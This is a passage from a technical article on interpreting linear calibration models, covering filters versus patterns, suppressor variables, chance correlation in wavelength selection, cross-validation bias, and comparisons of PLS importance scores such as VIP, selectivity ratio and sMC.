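Brain researchers face the same problem when they train a classifier on signals from many electrodes and want to know which electrodes pick up a mental process. Haufe and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows how strongly and in which direction each input varies with that signal. A regression vector is a filter, but a chemist who wants to know where protein absorbs needs a pattern.

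For a linear model, an analyst can calculate the pattern from the filter. Let w be the filter and w′x the model's output. Describe the inputs as a multiple of that output plus a remainder,

x = a(w′x) + e

and require that the remainder e be uncorrelated with the output, so that a accounts for everything in the inputs that varies linearly with it. Taking the covariance of both sides with w′x gives

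Cov(x)w = a Var(w′x) + 0

and therefore

a = Cov(x)w / Var(w′x)

In the error-free example, w = (1, −1). The first entry of Cov(x)w is 2 − 1 = 1 and the second is 1 − 1 = 0. The output is the analyte, which has a variance of one, so the pattern is (1, 0). This is correct, because the analyte contributes only to the first reading.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated data from 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each and fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, with and without penalties on the weights. All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were highly stable across data sets. Without a penalty, the filters' correlation with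 the true pattern was 0.44. A penalty that favours zero weights raised it to 0.65, and a ridge penalty raised it to 0.76. After conversion, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. The data followed the linear mixture that the method assumes, with signal and distractor independent, so the test shows how well the conversion works under favourable conditions.

The conversion also makes unstable weights look stable. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, the weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2) become the patterns (1.00, 0.98) and (0.98, 1.00). An analyst comparing these patterns would no longer confidently rank the two inputs in opposite orders, but still would not know which input the target depends on.

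An analyst can often get the same result without fitting a model, by calculating each input's covariance with the target. Least-squares weights are Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the target, so multiplying them by Cov(x) returns Cov(x, y). Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a least-squares model's pattern is proportional to these covariances, and in their simulation the covariances recovered the true pattern as well as the converted weights did. Converting the weights is more useful when the target is unknown, as when an algorithm separates brain signals without labels, or when the analyst wants to describe a particular model's output.

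Brain researchers still use the method. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers trained on connections between brain regions, to get weights with a physiological meaning. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by approximating the model linearly around each case.

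### When the analyte and the interferent are correlated

The pattern (1, 0) was correct because the analyte and the interferent were independent. Suppose instead that their correlation is 0.6 in the calibration samples, perhaps because wheat with more protein also tends to be wetter. The analyte is still x₁ − x₂, so the filter is still (1, −1). But the first reading's covariance with the analyte is now 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the second's is 0.6, so the pattern becomes (1.6, 0.6).

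If a chemist added one unit of pure analyte to a sample, the readings would still change by 1 and 0. The pattern instead describes how the readings differ on average between samples whose analyte content differs by one unit. Samples with more analyte also tend to contain more interferent, so the pattern includes the interferent's signal and shows an association rather than the analyte's causal effect. In the milk study, the pattern for one fatty acid would similarly include the signals of the others.

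Haufe and colleagues recognise this limit but argue that such a pattern is still interpretable, because the second reading does carry information about the analyte once the two substances are correlated. They also concede that data analysis can't show whether a correlation arises naturally or from a poorly designed experiment. A filter can also mislead by giving large weights to inputs that have no association with the analyte.

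The pattern also depends on how well the model isolates its target. When the substances vary independently, PLS with one latent variable uses only x₁ and predicts ½x₁, because x₂ has no covariance with the analyte. The filter gives x₂ a weight of zero, but the pattern is (2, 1). x₂ appears in the pattern because half of the model's output comes from the interferent, and x₂ varies with the interferent. The pattern therefore describes the output correctly but misrepresents the analyte. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues advise checking a model's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

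A pattern can predict the target perfectly without being causal. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show that what an analyst may conclude depends on the design of the experiment. If researchers assign a stimulus at random and then record brain activity, any activity associated with the stimulus must be an effect of it. But if they record activity before a person moves, activity associated with the movement may be a cause of it, or both may result from something unobserved. Similarly, chemists can read a pattern as a map of protein's effects only if they mix the samples themselves so that protein varies independently.

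### Does a suppressor matter?

Haufe and colleagues (2024) argue that an attribution score is unsuitable for most purposes if it can be high for an input that has no association with the target. They require important inputs to be associated with the target, and call this the "statistical association property". Most popular attribution methods lack this property because they give suppressors nonzero scores. A scientist who looks for new disease genes among the highest scores could waste years on an input that the model uses only to correct for something else.

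Weichwald and colleagues object to calling such inputs confounds, because the name implies that they can't be interpreted and that they spoil the interpretation of the other inputs. They prefer to say that these inputs provide "brain state context". They consider the ability to use them a strength of a predictive model, and attribute mistakes to careless interpretation.

The two sides mean different things by relevance. In the informational sense, a suppressor is irrelevant on its own, which is what the statistical association property tests, but relevant given the other inputs, which is what Weichwald and colleagues mean. It is also relevant in the functional sense, because the prediction falls by 0.1 if the second detector drifts upwards by 0.1. An engineer deciding which detector to check should therefore look at the filter. In the causal sense used for spectra, x₂ is irrelevant because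 the analyte does not absorb where x₂ is measured.

Whether a change in x₂ affects the prediction depends on what else changes with it. A detector fault that alters x₂ alone shifts the prediction. If water is the interferent, adding water to the sample raises both readings equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. Haufe and colleagues use a model of this kind to question what it means for a model to "use" an input, since the model's output is independent of the suppressor.

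This matters when someone checks a model for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The attribute may predict job performance in the data, or the model may be subtracting the attribute's influence from another input, such as a test score. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone. In the second case, removing the attribute would increase its influence on the predictions. In the two-reading example, the output x₁ − x₂ is uncorrelated with the interferent. Without x₂, the best prediction is ½x₁, whose correlation with the interferent is 0.71.

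An input with a large weight in the filter but a zero in the pattern is a suppressor, at least if a lack of correlation implies independence, as it does for jointly Gaussian data. Weichwald and colleagues show how to interpret the opposite combination. If an input responds to a randomly assigned stimulus but adds no information about the stimulus once the other inputs are known, the stimulus affects it only through other measured inputs. They applied this rule to brain recordings from 18 men instructed either to rest or to plan an arm movement. Some rhythms in higher brain areas appeared to respond to the instruction only through activity elsewhere in the cortex.

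These rules assume that the analyst can detect every dependence between an input and the target that remains once the other inputs are known. This is rarely possible with hundreds of nearly identical wavelengths, so a weight in the filter may appear to be zero only because there is too little data.

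## How does searching for the best wavelengths select noise?

Many chemists select a few wavelengths and fit a calibration model to those alone instead of the full spectrum. Selection is a blunt form of feature attribution, because it sorts wavelengths into those that matter and those that don't. It also adds a source of error beyond collinearity and suppression. A computer that compares thousands of combinations on the same few dozen samples will find some that fit by luck, and these can include wavelengths that carry only noise.

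### Why chemists select wavelengths at all

One reason to select only a few wavelengths is speed. Lestander, Leardi and Geladi, in *Selection of near infrared wavelengths using genetic algorithms*, wanted to measure the moisture of single seeds fast enough to sort them. Scanning more than 1,000 wavelengths takes too long, but a few sensors, each tuned to one narrow band, can take their readings at once.

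Selection can also lower the prediction error. Forina, Lanteri and colleagues (2004), in *Selection of useful predictors in multivariate calibration*, note that chemists often have many hundreds of wavelengths but only 50 to 100 calibration samples, because each laboratory analysis is slow and expensive. Useless wavelengths can make the predictions worse.

The remaining reason is that a model with five inputs is easier to read than one with 701. A wrong selection does the most damage when people select variables for this reason. Estienne, Vander Heyden and Massart (2001) describe in *Chemometrics and Modeling* how researchers in some fields assume that a variable the procedure keeps must influence the target, and then propose causal explanations.

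### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose a chemist tests 53 variables against a target, and all 53 are independent noise. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 5% significance test. The probability that none passes is 0.95⁵³, or about 7%, so the probability that at least one passes is about 93%. On average, between two and three pass.

With 31 samples, the best of 53 noise variables has an absolute correlation with the target of at least 0.44 half the time. Stepwise regression, the oldest selection method, adds variables one at a time based on their F statistics. A variable's F statistic is the drop in squared error when it enters, divided by the average squared error that remains. Forina and colleagues give 4 as the usual threshold. A single noise variable chosen in advance would pass this threshold about 5% of the time, but the best of 53 has an F statistic above 7 half the time.

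Combinations offer many more chances. There are 2,869,685 ways to choose five variables from 53, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose five wavelengths from 701. Five noise variables picked in advance would explain 17% of the variation among 31 samples on average, simply because the model has five weights to adjust. The best five of 53 would explain far more. (The subsets overlap, so they don't amount to millions of independent tries.)

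### How a genetic algorithm searches

Nobody can fit a trillion models, so chemists use shortcuts. A popular one is the genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. Broadhurst, Goodacre and colleagues (1997), in *Genetic algorithms as a method for variable selection in multiple linear regression*, describe the steps:

1. Write each candidate subset as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per wavelength. With eight wavelengths, 00110101 stands for a model that uses the third, fourth, sixth and eighth.
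2. Generate a large number of random strings.
3. Fit a calibration model to each subset and give it a score, called its fitness. The score might be the prediction error on samples that did not help fit the weights.
4. Draw pairs of strings at random, favouring those with good scores, and swap sections between them to make two new strings.
5. Flip an occasional digit. Without such mutations, a wavelength that every surviving string contains could never drop out.
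6. Repeat from the third step for many generations and keep the best string.

The algorithm scores whole subsets, so it can find wavelengths that are useful only together, such as an analyte band and a suppressor. Scoring whole subsets can also let a noise variable survive when it shares a string with good ones.

Broadhurst and colleagues tried the method on mass spectra, which count the fragments of each mass that a sample gives off when heated. Their spectra covered 150 masses, which take the place of wavelengths. One run, with 200 strings and 200 generations, scored about 32,000 subsets. The researchers split the spectra into one set for fitting the weights, a second for scoring the subsets, and a third that the search never used.

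In 84 spectra of a protein mixed with glycogen, selection lowered the prediction error. PLS on all 150 masses had an error of 7.5% on the untouched set, while five runs of the genetic algorithm with PLS had errors between 3.8% and 5.4%. But the runs chose quite different masses. When the researchers used ordinary regression instead of PLS, each run picked 19 to 23 masses, and no mass appeared in all five subsets. A chemist who interpreted the masses from a single run would have reached conclusions that depended on which run it was.

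Their other task was measuring a drug in 116 spectra of fermentation broth. Selecting masses reduced the error of PLS from 22% to 16% on the set that guided the search, but the improvement did not carry over to a set the search had not used. On that set, the selected models had errors of 27% to 29%, slightly worse than PLS on all masses. (The paper gives the error of PLS on all masses as 23.66% in one place and 26.65% in another.) Broadhurst and colleagues suggest that the algorithm chose masses that fitted the noise in both of the sets used in the search.

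### Planted noise variables

In real spectra, nobody knows for certain which selected wavelengths are noise. Jouan-Rimbaud, Massart and de Noord (1996), in *Random correlation in variable selection for multivariate calibration with a genetic algorithm*, solved this problem by using random variables, which are irrelevant by construction, so selecting one is always a mistake. Using near-infrared data and ordinary regression, they found that the genetic algorithm could select irrelevant variables even with a careful validation procedure.

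Their remedy was to run a forward selection within the subset that the genetic algorithm returned, starting with the best single variable and adding others one by one, as long as each improved the model enough. This greatly reduced the problem, which makes sense because a noise variable that was kept only for sharing a string with good wavelengths must now improve the model itself. The test is still biased if it uses the same samples, because the variables in the subset were already selected for performing well on them.

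In uninformative variable elimination, which Massart's group also developed, the chemist appends artificial noise variables to the spectra, perhaps as many as there are wavelengths, and scales them down until they are too small to affect the model. The chemist then fits a PLS model repeatedly, leaving out one sample each time, and records every weight. Each variable's score is its average weight divided by the standard deviation of that weight across the fits. The cut-off is the highest absolute score among the artificial variables. The chemist deletes every wavelength whose absolute score is below it and fits the final model to the rest.

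For example, a wavelength with an average weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 40, and one with an average weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.025 scores 20. If the best artificial variable scores 25, the method keeps the first wavelength and removes the second.

Any two of the fits share nearly all their samples, so the weights vary little between them and the scores are inflated. With 100 samples, the scores are about ten times larger than ordinary test statistics, so a score of 20 is equivalent to about 2 in an ordinary significance test. Comparing the real wavelengths with the artificial variables corrects for this inflation. Because there are many artificial variables, using their highest score as the cutoff also accounts for the number of wavelengths tested. Some noise can still pass. If 701 real wavelengths and 701 artificial ones were all independent noise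 of the same kind, each real one would have a 1 in 702 chance of beating all the artificial ones, so about one would pass on average.

In a comparison that included artificial data, Forina and colleagues rate the method among the most efficient of those that try to keep every informative variable. They also use noise to decide when to stop stepwise regression. They run the same procedure on a table of random numbers and accept only as many variables as have clearly higher F values than the random variables. Both methods keep a wavelength because its weight is dependable or because it improves the fit, so they can keep a suppressor as easily as an absorption band.

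### When cross-validation guides the search

If the search uses cross-validation predictions to choose between subsets of wavelengths, the left-out samples influence the result, even though they played no part in fitting the model's weights. Cross-validation therefore protects less against luck than it seems to.

Suppose 1,000 candidate subsets all have a true error of 10, and cross-validation estimates each error with an independent random deviation of about 1. The search will return the subset with the lowest estimate, around 6.8, and report that as its error, although the subset is no better than the others. Baumann and Baumann (2014), in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, call this model selection bias. The bias is smaller in a real search because the candidates overlap and their estimates are correlated.

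Cross-validating again after the search does not help. If the chemist used all the data to choose the wavelengths, the result is misleading, because each left-out portion already helped to choose the model. Fox and Monette (2026), in *Cross-validating model selection*, illustrate this mistake with 1,000 observations of a target and 100 predictors, all generated independently.

How many samples the search leaves out also affects how much noise it admits. With ordinary regression and many samples, adding a variable lowers the cross-validated error if its F statistic exceeds roughly

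1 + n/m

where n is the number of samples and m is the number used to fit the weights in each split. If the chemist leaves out one sample at a time, m is almost n and the threshold is about 2, which a noise variable passes 16% of the time. Leaving out 80% of the samples raises the threshold to 6, and the chance drops to 1.4%. Of 53 independent noise variables, about eight would pass the first threshold and fewer than one the second.

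Simulations and real data support this. Baumann, Albert and von Korff (2002), in *Part I. Search algorithm, theory and simulations*, favoured leaving out a large share of the samples. A companion paper, *A systematic evaluation of the benefits and hazards of variable selection*, tested this on four real data sets, two from near-infrared spectroscopy. Leaving out many samples gave better predictions with fewer variables in all four. Baumann and Baumann found that the search selected the largest number of irrelevant variables when one sample was left out and the smallest number when 80% were. With ordinary regression, however, the stricter search also missed many relevant variables, because a weak but real signal has to clear the same threshold as noise.

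Many genetic algorithms use an even weaker score than leave-one-out. According to *Variable selection with genetic algorithms using repeated cross-validation of PLS regression models* (Kepplinger, Filzmoser and Varmuza, 2017), most published ones measure how well the model fits the data, because they have to score so many subsets. Kepplinger and colleagues instead scored each subset by cross-validating PLS models over several random splits. Subsets chosen this way predicted samples outside the search better than subsets chosen with other scores.

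### Double cross-validation

A better scoring method reduces noise in the final subset, but the winning score still isn't an unbiased estimate of error. For that, the chemist needs samples that had no influence on the search. The chemist can set some aside, as Broadhurst and colleagues did, but with 60 samples in total, a set large enough to be reliable leaves too few for calibration.

Double cross-validation, also called cross model validation, uses the samples more efficiently. The chemist sets aside a test set and runs the complete search on the remaining samples, splitting them repeatedly to compare subsets of wavelengths. The selected model then predicts the test set. Next, the chemist puts the test samples back, sets aside others and starts the search from scratch. The error estimate is the average error over all the test sets.

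Baumann and Baumann checked the method on simulated data sets of 80 samples and 21 variables, six of which were relevant, and compared its estimates with the error on 5,000 fresh samples. They concluded that it estimates the prediction error without bias. They prefer it to a single test set, which can be unusually easy or hard by chance.

Kepplinger and colleagues are more cautious. They class repeated double cross-validation as internal validation because it draws on all the data over the repetitions, and internal validation tends to make predictions look too good. If a genetic algorithm uses double cross-validation as its fitness score, every sample influences the choice of wavelengths, so the chemist still needs a test set that the search never used. The estimate is free of selection bias only if the chemist reruns the whole genetic algorithm inside each round. This takes a lot of computation;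 one experiment by Baumann and Baumann required 160,000 runs of variable selection.

Each round can select different wavelengths, so the average error measures the search procedure rather than any one subset. If a chemist then runs the search on all samples, the final model is one that nobody has tested, and a low average error is no evidence that its wavelengths are the right ones.

### Chance correlation in drug design

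Drug designers met the same problem earlier, when trying to predict a compound's activity from properties of its molecules, such as size, charge and solubility in fat. Topliss and Costello (1972), in *Chance correlations in structure-activity studies using multiple regression analysis*, warned of it when the field was about ten years old. A year later, Unger and Hansch warned that without a qualitative idea of the mechanism, researchers would produce "statistical unicorns, beasts that exist on paper but not in reality". Despite these warnings, by 2004 the drug designer Hugo Kubinyi suspected that the literature contained thousands of meaningless correlations (*Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*).

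Kubinyi examined a standard data set with 31 compounds and 53 descriptors. There are 317,682 models with up to four descriptors, few enough for a computer to try them all. The best one uses three descriptors, explains 72% of the variation in activity and has an F value of 23.3.

To test whether luck could produce such a model, Kubinyi randomly shuffled the activity values among the compounds. This destroys any real link between descriptors and activity but leaves the correlations among the descriptors intact. When the same three descriptors were refitted to shuffled activities, 95% of the F values were below 6.6. Kubinyi points out that this is the wrong test, because a search had chosen those descriptors for the original data, but no search was run on the shuffled data. When the computer searched all 317,682 models again after each of 1,000 shuffles, the 95% limit rose to 12.3. The original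 model exceeds both limits, but a model with an F value of 10 would exceed only the first.

Collinearity makes lucky fits somewhat rarer. When Kubinyi replaced the real descriptors with 50 columns of random numbers, the 95% limit was 15.8, and even 30 random columns gave 13.0. The 53 real descriptors, with their limit of 12.3, therefore gave the search less room than 30 independent ones. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) confirms that random descriptors produce better chance fits than real ones and traces the difference to correlations among the real descriptors. It recommends comparing a model with both. Neighbouring wavelengths are far more alike than molecular descriptors, so a spectrum offers many fewer independent chances than its 701 columns suggest. (Researchers who look for meaningful neurons have a related control, in which they repeat the search on a network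 with random weights.)

Methods that don't select variables are also less prone to chance correlations. In the experiments of *The Probability of Chance Correlation Using Partial Least Squares (PLS)*, chance correlations were much rarer with PLS than with stepwise regression, and became rarer still as the number of descriptors grew far beyond the number of compounds. Selecting descriptors before running PLS can undo this advantage without any visible sign. Kubinyi's lecture slides on the same 31 compounds, *Variable Selection and Model Validation*, report that PLS explained 28% of the variation in cross-validation with all 53 descriptors and 67% with 11. But the 11 came from the ten best three-descriptor models, which were fitted to all the compounds, so every compound left out in cross-validation had already influenced the selection. Some of the gain may be real, but we can't tell how much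 from these figures.

The models passed the shuffling test but often predicted poorly. Kubinyi split the compounds at random into 21 for calibration and 10 for testing, searched for the best model, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 75% of the selected models explained more than 60% of the variation in leave-one-out cross-validation. Only 1.6% did so on the test compounds, and more than half predicted worse than simply using the average activity. Cross-validation was therefore badly misleading, although ten compounds make a harsh test because one outlier can ruin the score. In a set of 31 steroids, moving some compounds between the calibration and test sets changed the variation explained in the test set from 48% to 91%.

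Shuffling tests whether the data contain any association that the search can exploit, but it can't show that the winning model has the right descriptors. For the 31 compounds, the second-best model has an F value of 23.0 and shares only one of its three descriptors with the best.

### Real correlates and shared errors

Planted noise, double cross-validation and shuffling guard against inputs that correlate with the target only by chance. An input that has a real correlation with the target but no causal relationship to it passes all three. In the milk study, wavelengths that measure total fat predict an individual fatty acid in nearly every sample. Like wavelengths specific to the acid, they would score far above artificial noise and predict well in every test set, and the model's accuracy would collapse when a chemist shuffled the acid values. Kubinyi lists this among common faults as "no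 causal relationship (the storks)", after the old example of storks and birth rates.

The list also includes systematic errors in the target values. If the laboratory method overstates protein in moist grain, a good calibration model will learn to overstate it too, and may give weight to the water bands to do so. Every split of the data contains the same error, so the predictions will match the overstated values in the test set.

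Errors in the readings can have the same effect. Suppose a technician scans the wheat samples in order of protein content while the instrument's lamp slowly dims. Wavelengths that respond to the dimming will predict protein, and any random division of the samples will preserve the relationship. Shuffling makes the model look better founded than it is, because it also breaks the link between protein and the dimming. Scanning the samples in random order would prevent the error, and a test on another day or with another instrument could expose it.

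## Do importance scores find the right wavelengths when the answer is known?

A chemist can also fit one PLS model to the full spectrum and rank the wavelengths by an importance score calculated for each, without searching through subsets. Researchers use these scores on many kinds of data. *DSC curve fingerprints directly encode mechanical properties of aluminum alloys* (2026) applies one such score to 1,061 points of a heating curve to find the temperatures that best predict an alloy's mechanical properties. *Bioactive compound identification without fractionation* describes two such scores as a way to find the active compounds in plant extracts.

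To check the scores, researchers also test them on simulated data, where they decide themselves which inputs carry the signal.

### Four scores from one model

The simplest score is the regression weight bⱼ, which measures relevance in the functional sense.

Variable importance in projection (VIP) measures how much an input contributed to building the model. Each latent variable in a PLS model has its own list of weights, scaled here so that their squares add up to 1. The VIP of input j is

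VIPⱼ = √( p Σₖ SSₖ wⱼₖ² / Σₖ SSₖ )

where p is the number of inputs, wⱼₖ is the weight of input j in latent variable k, and SSₖ is the amount of variation in the target that latent variable k explains. An input gets a high VIP if it weighs heavily in the latent variables that explain the most.

The squared VIPs always average 1, so most chemists keep inputs with a VIP above 1. *Identifying the factors associated with cesarean section modeled with categorical correlation coefficients* reports recommended cut-offs from 0.83 to 1.21. An input with a VIP above 1 scores above average but may carry no signal. In a model with one latent variable, about a third of the inputs will exceed 1 even if the target and all the inputs are independent noise.

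The selectivity ratio measures how closely an input follows the model's output. The chemist regresses each input on the prediction ŷ and divides the variance that ŷ explains by the variance left over:

SRⱼ = explained variance / residual variance = rⱼ² / (1 − rⱼ²)

Here rⱼ is the correlation between input j and the prediction. The regression on ŷ is the same step that converts a filter into a pattern, so the selectivity ratio is a rescaled pattern. If the model predicts well, ŷ nearly equals the target, so the ratio ranks inputs by their own correlation with the target.

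Significance multivariate correlation (sMC) also splits each input into a part that follows the prediction and a remainder. But it takes the size of the first part from the regression vector instead of a new regression:

sMCⱼ = Var(ŷbⱼ/‖b‖²) / Var(xⱼ − ŷbⱼ/‖b‖²)

### One suppressor and two copies

In the earlier example, one detector reads the analyte plus the interferent, and another, the suppressor, reads the interferent alone. We now add a third detector that duplicates the first. The analyte and the interferent are still independent, each with a variance of one.

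PLS first weights each reading by its covariance with the analyte, which is 1 for both mixed readings and 0 for the suppressor. After scaling, the weights are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the resulting latent variable explains half of the variation in the analyte. Subtracting this latent variable from the readings reduces both mixed readings to zero, so the second latent variable consists only of what remains of the suppressor. It explains the other half of the variation, so the model predicts the analyte perfectly. The squared VIP is 3 × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0) = 0.75 for each mixed reading and 3 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 1.5 for the suppressor.

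| Input | Correlation with analyte | Regression weight | VIP | Selectivity ratio | sMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed reading | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Its copy | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Suppressor | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Only the selectivity ratio ranks the mixed readings above the suppressor. It also gives each mixed reading the same score it would have without its copy, whereas the other scores split the credit between the two. With ten mixed readings instead of two, each would have a regression weight of 0.1 and a VIP of 0.74, while the suppressor's VIP would rise to 2.35. Measuring the same wheat in finer steps within protein's band, but not elsewhere, could therefore make every wavelength in that band look less important.

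However, the selectivity ratio has the same weakness as the pattern. When the analyte and the interferent have a correlation of 0.6, the suppressor's ratio rises from 0 to 0.56, even though the analyte still does not absorb there.

The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of score. *Variable selection in multi-block regression* (Biancolillo, Liland and colleagues, 2016) describes an F-test for each of the two ratios. With 100 samples, a selectivity ratio must exceed about 1.4, which requires a correlation of at least 0.76 with the prediction. The sMC test first multiplies the ratio by n − 2, so a ratio above about 0.04 passes. In the example, the selectivity ratio test would reject all three readings, and the sMC test would accept all three. With ten mixed readings, the sMC test would reject all ten and keep only the suppressor.

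Biancolillo and colleagues find the F-test on the selectivity ratio too strict for some data and propose keeping every input with an above-average ratio instead. In the three-reading example, this rule would select the two mixed readings. Applied to sMC, it would select only the suppressor.

### Disagreement among chemists

Tran, Afanador and colleagues introduced sMC in 2014 because they saw problems with the older scores. According to Tran's MathWorks page, *sMC, Variable Importance Selection in PLS*, the main source of variation in the spectra can distort both VIP and the selectivity ratio, even if that variation has little to do with the target.

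The example shows how this can happen with the selectivity ratio. If the chemist stops after one latent variable, the model uses only the mixed readings, and half of the variance in its output comes from the interferent. The suppressor therefore gets a selectivity ratio of 1, although its weight in the model is zero and its sMC is 0.

Kvalheim (2020) makes the opposite criticism in *Variable importance*, that sMC mixes predictive and unrelated variation because it uses the regression vector directly. The three-reading example supports this. In the full model, sMC splits the suppressor into −0.67 × analyte and a remainder of interferent + 0.67 × analyte. Both parts contain analyte, although the reading contains none. Their variances, 0.44 and 1.44, add up to 1.89, although the reading has a variance of only 1. With the selectivity ratio, the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add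 up to the variance of the reading.

Kvalheim's objection is therefore decisive for a chemist who wants to know which readings vary with the analyte. sMC works more like a significance test on regression weights, and it is reasonable to use it as one. Neither score can correct for a bad model, and MathWorks warns that a poor PLS model can make sMC scores misleading.

Comparisons on real data have not settled which score is best. *Comparison of the variable importance in projection (VIP) and of the selectivity ratio* (Farrés, Platikanov and colleagues, 2015) tested both scores on three prediction problems: sensory ratings of water from its chemistry, past sea temperatures from organic compounds in sediment, and the number of offspring of water fleas from gene activity. The selectivity ratio was better for predicting the sensory ratings and the offspring. For the sea temperatures, VIP selected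 compounds that were easier to interpret. But that partly means they fitted what the researchers already knew, so it is weak evidence that VIP would find something unexpected.

Biancolillo and colleagues came to a similar view of VIP when they measured polyunsaturated fat in 69 emulsions of water, whey protein and five oils. They used Raman spectra, which record how vibrating bonds shift the wavelength of scattered light. VIP selected two to three times as many points as the selectivity ratio and covered more of the expected bands, including one where carbon–carbon double bonds vibrate. Whey protein also produces a signal there, so whether the selectivity ratio should have included that band depends on whether the chemist wants every band to which the fat contributes or only those specific to it.

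Kvalheim, Arneberg and colleagues (2014), in *Variable importance in latent variable regression models*, distinguish inputs that help both prediction and interpretation from those that are crucial for prediction but contain a lot of unrelated variation. They show that selecting inputs only for prediction can discard those most specific to the target.

*Majority scoring with backward elimination in PLS for high dimensional spectrum data* combines two scores, VIP and the selectivity ratio, on the grounds that several measures may give a more consistent selection. However, both scores come from the same type of model and the same samples, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

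### Simulations with four kinds of input

Biancolillo and colleagues simulated data for which the right answer is known. Five independent latent variables generate the inputs, and only three of them affect the target. Relevant inputs depend only on those three, and irrelevant inputs depend only on the other two. "Relevant but not selective" inputs depend on all five, like a wavelength where both the analyte and an interferent absorb. The remaining inputs are pure noise.

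They varied the number of samples, the noise and the number of inputs of each kind, giving 729 settings, each with 400 inputs, and repeated each setting 100 times. On average, the selectivity ratio selected 82% of the relevant inputs and none of the irrelevant ones. VIP selected 58% of the relevant inputs and 8% of the irrelevant ones, while sMC, with its F-test, selected 92% and 70%. The average prediction errors on new samples were 0.141 for VIP and the selectivity ratio and 0.144 for sMC, so a chemist who compared only prediction errors would hardly have noticed that the methods selected such different inputs.

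Westad and Marini (2022), in *Variable Selection and Redundancy in Multivariate Regression Models*, used the same scheme with 100 samples and 500 inputs: 50 relevant, 100 relevant but not selective, 100 irrelevant and 250 noise. They added noise to the inputs and the target, 5% in one version and 10% in the other. For the selectivity ratio and sMC, they kept inputs with above-average scores. They also tested uninformative variable elimination, a genetic algorithm and covariance selection. Covariance selection picks the input with the largest squared covariance with the target, subtracts its contribution from the data and repeats.

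The table gives the average percentage of each kind of input that each method selected, with 5% noise and then with 10%.

| Method | Relevant | Relevant but not selective | Irrelevant | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIP | 55.0 / 57.4 | 60.9 / 61.2 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Selectivity ratio | 54.0 / 59.0 | 44.9 / 52.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| sMC | 54.6 / 57.6 | 44.2 / 49.8 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 5.4 |
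| Uninformative variable elimination | 79.4 / 63.6 | 79.0 / 65.6 | 12.7 / 7.4 | 5.1 / 5.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.8 / 53.8 | 45.5 / 55.8 | 15.7 / 22.7 | 8.6 / 13.0 |
| Covariance selection | 3.4 / 4.2 | 5.7 / 5.2 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

VIP and the selectivity ratio selected almost no irrelevant inputs but missed more than 40% of the relevant ones, probably because the simulation draws each input's response to the latent variables at random. Some relevant inputs therefore respond only weakly, and a cut-off at the average score removes them. A low score in this simulation is thus poor evidence that an input is irrelevant.

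The percentages understate the genetic algorithm's errors because there are so many noise inputs. At the lower noise level, it selected about 108 inputs on average, and about 37 of them (35%) were irrelevant or noise. At the higher level, the share was 40%. VIP's share was about 3% at both levels. Covariance selection found few relevant inputs because it is designed to return a small set without redundancy.

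sMC did much better here than in the simulation by Biancolillo and colleagues, where it accepted 70% of the irrelevant inputs. The two simulations differ in noise and size, but the stricter cut-off probably explains much of the improvement. With the same rule for both scores and 5% noise, sMC and the selectivity ratio gave almost identical results.

### What the simulation counts as relevant

The irrelevant inputs in this scheme can act as suppressors for the inputs that are relevant but not selective. Uninformative variable elimination and the genetic algorithm both selected irrelevant inputs more often than noise inputs, as expected if some of them improved the predictions. The simulation counts each irrelevant input selected as an error, which is right for a chemist who wants to know where the analyte absorbs but wrong for finding which readings the model needs.

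VIP ranked the suppressor first in the three-reading example but selected few irrelevant inputs here, probably because there was less to suppress. With 50 clean inputs, the first latent variables can explain most of the target, so the later ones, where suppressors enter, have little effect on the VIP scores. Biancolillo and colleagues found that VIP selected about 20% of the irrelevant inputs when there were few inputs of each kind. In a wheat spectrum, where few wavelengths reflect only one substance, VIP may give suppressors high scores more often than it did in the table.

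The simulation also suits the methods it tests. A few latent variables generate both the inputs and the target through linear formulas, which is the structure PLS assumes. The simulation defines an input as relevant if it responds to a predictive latent variable, and the selectivity ratio measures nearly the same thing. The results therefore show how well the scores recover that structure from noisy data and how often they select inputs that are pure noise, but not how the scores would perform if light scattering made the relationship non-linear, or if hundreds of neighbouring wavelengths were nearly identical.

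More importantly for causal claims, the latent variables in the simulation are independent, so an input can be associated with the target only if it responds to something that helps determine the target. In the milk study, the fatty acids rise and fall together. If the simulation included such correlations, the selectivity ratio would give high scores to wavelengths where the target acid does not absorb. A score with almost no false positives in the table can therefore still fail to identify causally relevant wavelengths in natural samples.

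### Diesel fuel and drug molecules

Westad and Marini also analysed two real data sets. In the first, they predicted the freezing temperature of diesel fuel from near-infrared absorbance at 401 wavelengths between 750 and 1550 nanometres, with 116 samples for calibration and 115 for testing. The right wavelengths are unknown for this data set, because a freezing temperature has no absorption band of its own.

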